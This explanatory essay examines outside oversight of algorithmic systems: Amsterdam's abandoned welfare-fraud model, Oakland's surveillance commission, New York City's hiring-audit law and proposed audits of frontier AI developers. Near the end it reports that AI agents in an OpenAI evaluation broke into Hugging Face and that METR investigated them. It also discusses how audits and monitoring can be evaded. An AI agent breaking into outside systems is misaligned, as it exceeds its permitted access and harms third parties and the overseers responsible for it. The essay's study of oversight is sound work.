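After finding a strong bias against migrants, the team reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted. For instance, ten cases with a weight of 0.8 each influence the model about as much as eight ordinary cases. Cases with real errors counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one. For cases without errors, the team did the opposite.

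| | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged, by nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch applicants, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in testing | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Dutch applicants | Women, by 22% |

The original model had also been nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Reweighting almost closed that gap in testing, and the new model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the gap between nationalities in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city later said it had not considered whether applicants had children in its bias analysis.

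Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate advising the city, had warned that equal results for migrants and non-migrants overall could still hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

In the spring and summer of 2023, Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. According to the Pulitzer Center, the model flagged more people than the old process did and was no better than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved scrutiny. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account is better supported because they published their data, while the city's summary gives no figures. The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers sorted the same applications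 during the pilot. If they didn't, the comparison with humans is weak.

Calling the bias result inconclusive may have been fair. If half of the 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 80 of them, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 wrongly flagged women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. If the model had instead wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, chance would produce a gap at least that large less than 4% of the time.

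Lighthouse Reports thinks the model flagged too many people because its threshold was too low, as one might expect when half the training cases were suspicious. Raising the threshold would have been easy, but it is harder to explain why the bias changed direction, and therefore to promise that the bias would not change again.

### What the Participation Council objected to

The Participation Council had up to 15 members. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), the ordinance that created it, reserved at least a third of the seats for welfare clients speaking for themselves and the rest for organisations that represented clients. City employees who worked on welfare could not join. The city also had to ensure that clients did not suffer for being members, which mattered because they depended for their income on the office they were criticising.

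The council could give advice with or without being asked, and the city's executive had to take that advice into account, but the council could not block a project. When the city asked for advice, the council had four weeks to answer, with one possible four-week extension, and the executive would disregard late advice.

In late 2021 the Smart Check team showed the council the model's purpose, its data and inputs, the bias analysis so far, and how it would change the work of staff. Two more meetings followed. In March 2022, two months before the test that found strong bias against migrants, the council advised the city to stop. It objected that:

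- using an applicant's year of birth as a sign of risk was discriminatory;
- processing everyone's personal data this way was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent;
- the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

The city could answer the first objection by changing the model, and it did. It removed age and reduced the number of inputs.

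The second objection was to the purpose of the system. A model that flagged only the three fraudulent applications in every hundred would pass any test for wrongful flags, but the city would still have run 97 honest people's records through a fraud model because they had asked for help. A bias test compares how a model treats different groups of applicants. The city can't use it to decide whether to score applicants at all, because that depends on how much intrusion people think is justified to catch the three fraudulent applications.

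The city had good arguments on that question. Caseworkers already checked every application, and finding an error early can save an applicant from debt. Smart Check was also meant to find honest mistakes, so the 3% fraud figure understates what it might have found. Unlike better fairness scores, these arguments addressed the objection, though council members could still reasonably reject them.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the full council would never have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system. The council's resistance is consistent with a study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, which found that benefit recipients fundamentally rejected AI in welfare decisions and that offering a right of appeal raised their trust only slightly.

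### How the project ended

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. Elected city councillors heard of it only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that the city was informing councillors rather than asking them to decide.

In November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to end the project, arguing that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown enough benefit to justify that risk. The project team wanted to keep testing for about another year. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. City councillors agreed with his decision in April 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000,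 plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

openresearch.amsterdam credits citizen participation with a crucial role, which is true of the choice of inputs. But the alderman stopped Smart Check over uncertain bias, after a live test on the people the council had wanted to protect. If the pilot had produced equal error rates, the council's main objection would have been just as strong, and the city would probably have continued.

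Bodaar now says the city will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, is less satisfied with the decision because it sent applicants back to caseworkers whose judgements the city had also found biased. Amsterdam promised a report on that human bias but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agrees that the old process discriminates and says the council has always said so.

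De Zwart asks why the city doesn't build a model to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model might use much the same records and make just as many errors, but people flagged by mistake would get an unnecessary offer of help instead of an investigation.

The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. According to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly. The decision does not mention Smart Check. A year later, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) set up a smaller advisory council, which former members of the Participation Council may not join. In the meantime, the city had to consult clients' organisations, but no ordinance spelled out their rights.

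### Oakland: a review the law requires

Oakland, California, has a Privacy Advisory Commission with nine seats, one for each of seven districts, one at-large and one for the mayor's representative. Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026) explains that a city agency that wants new surveillance technology must first get the commission's recommendation and then the city council's approval for a policy on its use. The agency must also report every year on how it used the technology. After reading the report, the commission can advise that the benefits outweigh the costs and that rights are safe, that the city should change the policy, or that it should stop using the technology, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2025).

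In 2025 the Oakland police wanted a $2.25 million contract with Flock Safety, whose cameras automatically read the licence plates of passing cars. The contract would keep nearly 300 cameras running and add new ones. In October the commission voted 4–2 against it because of the risks of sharing data and doubts about the company, according to the Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025). A city council committee then split 2–2. The full council approved the plan 7–1 on 16 December, according to Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025).

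The council did not follow the commission, but it may have acted on some of the commission's concerns. Particle News' *Oakland council approves two year Flock deal to expand license plate camera network* lists amendments that ban sharing data with immigration authorities and require quarterly independent audits. A lawsuit over data sharing was also under way, so the commission may not have been the reason for these amendments.

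Like the Participation Council, Oakland's commission can only advise. But Oakland's eight elected politicians had to vote in public after the commission gave its advice, and residents can hold them all to account for their votes. Amsterdam's councillors had no such vote before the pilot. Oakland's commission also keeps its access after a vote goes against it. In June 2026 it reviewed the police's annual report on the plate readers, which recorded about 638 million readings in 2025.

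A review body can also be much weaker than either of these. Avila (2026), in *Palm Springs Police create citizen oversight board for Flock cameras*, describes a five-member board that the police in another Californian city created themselves. The board reports to the police, who have not publicly identified its members.

### Do such bodies deserve a say?

Fifteen people cannot speak for all of Amsterdam's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients, just as four commissioners cannot speak for all of Oakland. Flock Safety's *Oakland City Council Votes 7–1 to Continue Contract with Flock* (2025) lists Chinatown business owners and the Oakland branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, among the contract's supporters. The company has an obvious interest, but these supporters are also residents, and some have been victims of crime. The small size of these groups and the division among residents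 are a good reason to leave the final decision to elected politicians, but a weaker reason to ignore an advisory body, whose job is to make sure those politicians hear from people they might otherwise overlook.

These bodies sometimes support the tools they review. In April 2026 the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2026) gave another police tool a favourable recommendation, finding that its benefits outweighed its costs.

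Critics also doubt that ordinary members can understand the technology. Rotterdam set up an algorithm advisory council, the Algoritmeadviesraad, whose annual report describes a membership of academic experts. Experts are better placed to find a flaw in a reweighting method, but they have no special authority on whether a city should treat applicants as suspects. Lay members can also manage more detail than critics expect. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) went through Flock's contract terms and warned that the city's plans would put all its active police surveillance on one company's platform. Its review was brief because it had received the main agreement only days before, and such delays can limit a review as much as a lack of expertise can.

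If plate readers help the police catch violent criminals, some people will be hurt while a commission deliberates. Amsterdam limited the delay by setting deadlines, and four weeks is short compared with the four years the city worked on Smart Check. A large and lasting change can justify a longer wait, which is why Berkeley's Police Accountability Board asked for one in *Police Accountability Board's Surveillance Technology Recommendations for Item 26* (2026). In Oakland, about two months passed between the commission's vote and the council's. Eight months after the council's vote, the city had still not signed the contract, according to a local reporter interviewed by the Oakland Review of Books, and nobody had publicly explained why.

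## New York City's audit requirement for hiring software

Amsterdam chose to test its welfare model for bias, whereas New York City requires employers to arrange similar tests of software that helps them decide whom to hire or promote. The city's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial software. It relies mainly on public disclosure. An outside auditor calculates how applicants of each sex and race fare, and the employer must post the results where job seekers can read them.

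### What the law requires

According to DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144*, the law applies to jobs in the city and remote jobs associated with an office there. It covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to substantially assist or replace human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three situations that meet this test: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people had reached.

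The law can therefore cover the same software at one company but not at another. It applies if an employer gives a program's score a weight of 40% and the interview and references 30% each, but not if the score gets 40% and the interview 60%.

An employer that uses a covered tool must:

- have an independent auditor test it for bias every year;
- post a summary of the latest audit on its website;
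- tell candidates that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses, ten business days in advance according to *Pramana* (2026).

The notice must also explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for example to accommodate a disability. Many candidates can therefore avoid the tool only by not applying.

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement, which could greatly change the total fine for a large employer.

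### Selection rates and impact ratios

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 80 women:

- selection rate for men: 40/100 = 0.40
- selection rate for women: 24/80 = 0.30
- impact ratio for women: 0.30/0.40 = 0.75

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace civil rights laws, generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb for deciding what to investigate, and a ratio below 0.8 does not by itself prove illegal discrimination.

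New York City's Local Law 144 sets no passing score. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.75, or 0.30, and keep using the tool without violating the law, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

The ratio alone doesn't show how strong the evidence is. With as few applicants as in the example, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time even if the tool treated men and women alike. The ratio also doesn't account for who was qualified. Fairness measures can conflict on this and other points, as they did in Amsterdam.

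Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) object in *Local Law 144* that this can miss bias elsewhere in the range of scores. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.11. Filippi and colleagues worked for Holistic AI, which sells these audits, so they had no obvious interest in criticizing the audits.

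### What 155 students could find

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers in late 2023. The students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, for up to 30 minutes each. Most of the employers came from a list of those that had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for restaurants or warehouses.

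The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice an employer sent only to applicants. They also missed two audits that employers later supplied by email, which suggests that real job seekers would have trouble finding them too.

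An employer without a covered tool has nothing to publish, so these numbers do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. The 14 audits would mean 70% compliance if 20 of the 267 employers used covered tools, but only 10% if 140 did. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are violating the law.

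Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and no one else has a formal way to challenge their decision. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

A longer search had similar results. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit report published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, from about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but nobody knows how much of that software the law covers.

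### Good scores and missing audits

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but the published audits may not be typical. In a companion study, Lara Groves and others interviewed people in the audit industry, who said that in their experience many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results.

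An employer can save money by hiding an audit it has paid for. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit that could cost far more than the city's fines, while an employer with a ratio of 0.95 has much less to fear. A rule that requires publication but sets no passing score therefore gives the employers with the worst results the strongest reason to hide them. This fits the pattern in the data, though it doesn't prove that any particular employer hid a bad result.

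Gerchick and colleagues report that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with only 9 of the 386 ratios being that low, because each report contains many ratios. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report, since auditors calculate a ratio for each sex, each race and each combination. If every ratio independently had a 9 in 386 chance of being low, about half of reports that size would contain at least one low ratio. All of the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

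The calculations also leave out applicants who did not give their race or sex. There were such applicants in 83% of the audits, and in several audits they far outnumbered those who had given this information. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.90, and another 50 applicants don't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 36/150, or 0.24, and the ratio would fall to 0.60. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.43.

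Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%.

Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids misleading ratios based on a handful of people, but it often leaves the audits with no results for Native American or Pacific Islander applicants.

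The law allows audits to use "test data" instead of data from real applicants when an employer has too few real cases, and 16% of the reports did so. In at least one audit, the scores came from a random number generator, and random scores will show little bias whatever the real tool does.

Even real data may come mostly from other companies, because employers that use the same tool can pool their records. If one employer interviews everyone who scores above 50 and another only those above 90, a pooled audit can't show how either cut-off affects applicants.

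### Who pays the auditor and who has the data

The law requires an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or the result. But the employer chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different firm next year. Gerchick and colleagues mention the risk of "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to approve of its tool. One auditor they studied judged whether tools passed, and they found no published audit in which a tool had failed. That could mean the auditor was lenient, or that clients with failing tools didn't publish the audits.

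Auditors also need data that their clients may not have, because most employers lease their hiring software and the vendor keeps the training data and the inner workings. The auditors Groves interviewed described serious trouble getting the data they needed. They also worried that the law left so much open to interpretation that dishonest companies could cherry-pick. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, similarly note that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can exclude certain periods of past data, as long as it discloses this.

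### The Comptroller checks the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly in response to complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective".

The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. An IT company's summary, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives the number of test calls as 12. With so few calls, the true share that fail to reach the department could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%, and even 43% would be bad.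 The same summary counts only two real complaints in two years.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. The department had largely failed to use the technical experts available to it in another city office. Both reviews covered only companies that researchers had already found to have published audits, so neither could measure how many other companies should have published one but had not.

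Timko and Schmidt describe the city's response. Their employer, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement. The department said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and too few resources to rely on anything but complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions, better tracking of complaints and more use of outside expertise. But it refused to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

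The lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply, because applicants rarely know that software rejected them, let alone how much weight the employer gave its score. If employers illegally used unaudited tools on 10,000 applicants, one in 500 realised it and called the hotline, and a quarter of the calls got through, the department would receive five complaints.

Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the city could fix this part of the problem without changing the law.

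### New leadership in 2026

The department's commissioner is now Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research division, and that Levine has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

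More staff would help the department look for missing audits, but they would still have to find out how much weight each employer gives its software.

Federal policy has moved in the opposite direction. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo from June argued that enforcement based on unequal outcomes conflicts with the main US law against job discrimination. If federal agencies act on the memo, employers that publish a low ratio will have less to fear from them. But private lawsuits over hiring software continue, so employers still have an incentive to hide bad results.

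### What the law achieved, and what a new text could repair

One employer told Wright and colleagues that it no longer used hiring software for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found others that had backed away from it even though nobody was enforcing the law. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to improve the industry by making employers pause, measure what their software does and ask whether they need it. The law also created a market for auditors and a public record of 116 audits, however flawed, that researchers can criticise in detail.

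Nobody knows whether discrimination fell. An employer that drops its software goes back to human reviewers, who may be more biased or less.

The most valuable change would be to broaden the law's scope. Wright and colleagues want it to cover any system that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer claims to give the result. The city could also require employers that consider themselves exempt to file a short statement explaining why. An employer with neither an audit nor a statement would then clearly be in violation.

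Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the city before using a tool, and that the city publish all the audits in one place. Employers would have to keep old audits online, since some had replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Auditors would get more access to the software, measure bias at the cut-offs employers actually use, and show how much the missing applicants could change the result. A new law could also deal with the fees by having the city assign auditors and pay them from a fund that employers pay into.

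A passing score would give a bad result consequences, but it is harder to get right because a simple floor of 0.8 would also fail fair tools. If a tool selects 40% of every group in the long run, and one group has only 20 applicants, that group's ratio will fall below 0.8 about a quarter of the time by chance. A sensible floor would have to account for the number of applicants.

Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) compares laws in other states that create different incentives. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, so publishing the figures does not make a biased tool acceptable. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices instead of audits, but courts may consider an employer's efforts to test for bias when someone sues. This gives employers a reason to test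 their tools, but not to publish the results.

Wright and colleagues also want employers to publish figures for the alternative to the software. A woman who learns that a tool has an impact ratio of 0.75 for women may want a person to read her application instead. She can't know whether that would improve her chances unless the employer has measured the impact ratio for its human reviewers too.

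## Outside audits of the largest AI developers

An auditor working under New York City's hiring law calculates impact ratios for one piece of software. A company that trains frontier models is much harder to audit because product tests miss many of the things that can go wrong there. A thief might copy the model, staff might run an unreleased version with its safeguards off, or a manager might overrule the safety team a week before launch.

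In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose audits that would cover all of this. Outside auditors would use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that would gain from such audits, including the testing company UL Solutions. That is a reason to check their case carefully, though they are frank about what auditors can't yet do.

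### What an auditor would look at

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction or encouragement of self-harm. Testing a model is useful mainly for the first two. For the others, an auditor would need to interview staff and see records of training, computing use and management decisions.

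A model may refuse every dangerous request in testing, but a thief who copies it can retrain it to comply. The auditor therefore has to check security, including who can copy the model and whether anyone would notice.

A company can also cause harm with a model it has never released. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents in one of its own evaluations when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some of the agents ran on an internal model, which an audit limited to OpenAI's public products would not have covered.

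An auditor could also look for evidence of how the company made its decisions, including who approved a release, which employees objected, and whether anyone with authority answered them. If the company has publicly committed to a safety review before launch, the minutes should show that it completed the review before setting the launch date.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much the auditor takes on trust, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

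| Level | What the auditor relies on | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, mostly about one system | Yes, the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, fewer of the company's own statements, and a broader look at the company | Yes, as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across all relevant systems and processes | No |
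| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out any deception that would matter | No |

Suppose a developer claims that a filter against requests for help with biological weapons was active on all traffic in June. The numbers and methods below are invented to illustrate what each level might add.

At AAL-1, the auditor reads the company's description of the filter and sends 3,000 test messages through ordinary accounts. If the filter screens all of them, the auditor can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that less than about 0.1% of messages sent that way go unscreened. The auditor would catch a company that had never switched the filter on, but not one that had exempted a large business customer or that recognised the auditor's accounts and treated them differently.

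At AAL-2, the auditor sees the software settings, interviews engineers and draws 3,000 messages at random from the company's logs, including those of business customers and employees. If every message has a record of the filter's decision, the limit is again 0.1%, but it now applies to everything in the logs. The company could no longer hide the exemption by leaving it out of its description, though it could still hide traffic that never reached the logs.

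An AAL-3 auditor would therefore test whether the logs are complete. If the company's chips did 100 units of work in June and the logs account for 97, someone would have to trace the other three, which might be research, maintenance or customers using the model without the filter.

That comparison fails if the company has falsified both the logs and the chip records. To rule this out at AAL-4, the auditor might need measuring devices inside the data centre that the company cannot tamper with.

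Even a perfect audit result would show only that the filter was on. The filter might have screened every message and still missed half of the dangerous ones, so someone also has to choose claims that are worth auditing.

The result would also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list its assumptions and expire automatically when one of them stops being true. The finding about the filter would expire if the company replaced the filter or added a new way to access the model.

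### Illinois: an annual audit from 2028

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), its law, SB 315, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later retraining. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year need an audit. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

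The law covers catastrophic risks, defined as those where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an AI without meaningful human oversight, or an AI that escapes control. Harm to 1,000 teenagers in 1,000 separate chatbot conversations would probably fall outside the definition.

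Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the law. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased models and how it manages their internal use. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version the governor signed, lists ten such subjects but sets no minimum standard for most of them.

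The auditor therefore mainly judges whether the company kept its own promises. A company that promises two months of outside testing for every model and once stops after six weeks may get a bad report, while one that promises "appropriate" testing and spends an afternoon on it may get a good one. This gives companies a reason to promise less, although they must publish their frameworks, and customers can compare them.

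An auditor might still be able to assess safety. In the engrossed text, the section auditors check also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. An auditor could argue that enforcing this rule requires checking whether the evidence supports a claim like "the risk is very low". Nobody will know whether auditors read the law this way until the first reports appear.

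The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. It can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but the engrossed text requires it to describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can.

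Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. As with New York City's hiring law, a company with a terrible audit might prefer paying the fine to publishing it, but the Illinois attorney general would at least know which companies owed a report.

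The law does not let the auditor or the attorney general halt a release because of a bad audit. Starting in 2027, the engrossed text bars large developers from operating a frontier model in Illinois unless they have filed a disclosure statement, with a penalty of $1,000 a day for violations. But the statement covers names, addresses and owners, so the developer of a dangerous model could still meet the requirement.

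The Daily Herald reports that after hearing concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others, lawmakers clarified who can serve as an auditor, what the audit must cover and how company secrets are protected. They also moved the bill's effective date from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue under it.

### California: certified verifiers and a register

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organisations", which are outside bodies that can assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

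*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that California's Government Operations Agency must certify verification organisations by 1 January 2028. The Illinois audits begin on the same day. If California takes until then, developers will have to choose their first Illinois auditors without a list of certified ones.

Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor, who needs "demonstrated competence" but no licence. California will certify verifiers, but Fox-Sowell mentions no duty for developers to hire one. According to Latham & Watkins, the state's earlier frontier law, SB 53, requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require an audit.

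In *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53's approach of letting companies design their own safety practices while the state gathers evidence and checks their claims. This is sensible when nobody yet knows which practices work best. But the checking has to be good, and they think California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

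### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence", its term for AI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers of protection: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and its supporters claim only that it is "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves".

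The accord gave no dates. In December the companies agreed to some with the administration's AI task force, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

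The companies will hire auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due. Hiring them early could be useful if they object to a weak draft, but auditors who help write the standards will later be judging their own work. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every required date without having been audited.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. It would therefore also be hard to say that a company had hired the wrong auditor. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter rules on qualifications. The criticism is still right, since two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of completely different quality.

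| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor judges | Whether the company followed the law and its own framework | Compliance with state law, by Fox-Sowell's account | Whether the company's safety controls work |
| Who sees the report | The public and state officials, with redactions | Fox-Sowell mentions no rule on publication | A committee of the company's board |
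| Who can halt a release over a bad audit | Only the company | Fox-Sowell mentions no power to halt one | Only the company |

Audits under the accord come closest to assessing safety itself, because an auditor has to consider what a control prevents to judge whether it works. But the company writes the standards and has not promised to publish the findings. The Illinois audit is narrower, but the public will be able to read it.

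The accord probably can't replace the Illinois audit either, because it is voluntary and so doesn't require audits. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own rules, but under the engrossed text, the federal document must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

Other designs would give outsiders more power. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the digital rights nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, describes proposals for a single independent testing body, for outside assessors embedded in AI companies, and for a government body that approves systems before release. Only the last proposal clearly includes the power to block a release.

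### Who hires the auditor

Illinois forbids a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making payment depend on the audit's result. These rules are necessary, but they don't stop a developer from refusing to rehire an auditor whose findings it dislikes.

Suppose that each year a company has a 90% chance of rehiring an auditor it likes. The auditor can then expect this many further audits:

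0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9

If one harsh report cuts the auditor's yearly chance of being rehired to 50%, the expected number of future audits falls to 0.5 / (1 − 0.5), or 1. The auditor therefore loses eight expected audits by writing the report, even though the company paid for it in full.

An auditor that charges nothing has a similar problem if it depends on the company for access. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is unusually open about the terms. Two METR employees and a contractor from another research group spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no fee but used about $400,000 in free credits for running OpenAI's models.

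OpenAI set the range of dates the researchers could investigate. The inquiry did not cover earlier incidents, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. The researchers had planned two days on site, but after they raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a more complete set, which METR thought greatly strengthened the report.

OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general terms of the work, and it allowed METR to publish at most thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report says so. But METR changed some of the emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. It wrote that it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and that this had affected "judgment calls" in the drafting, but it stood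 by its conclusions.

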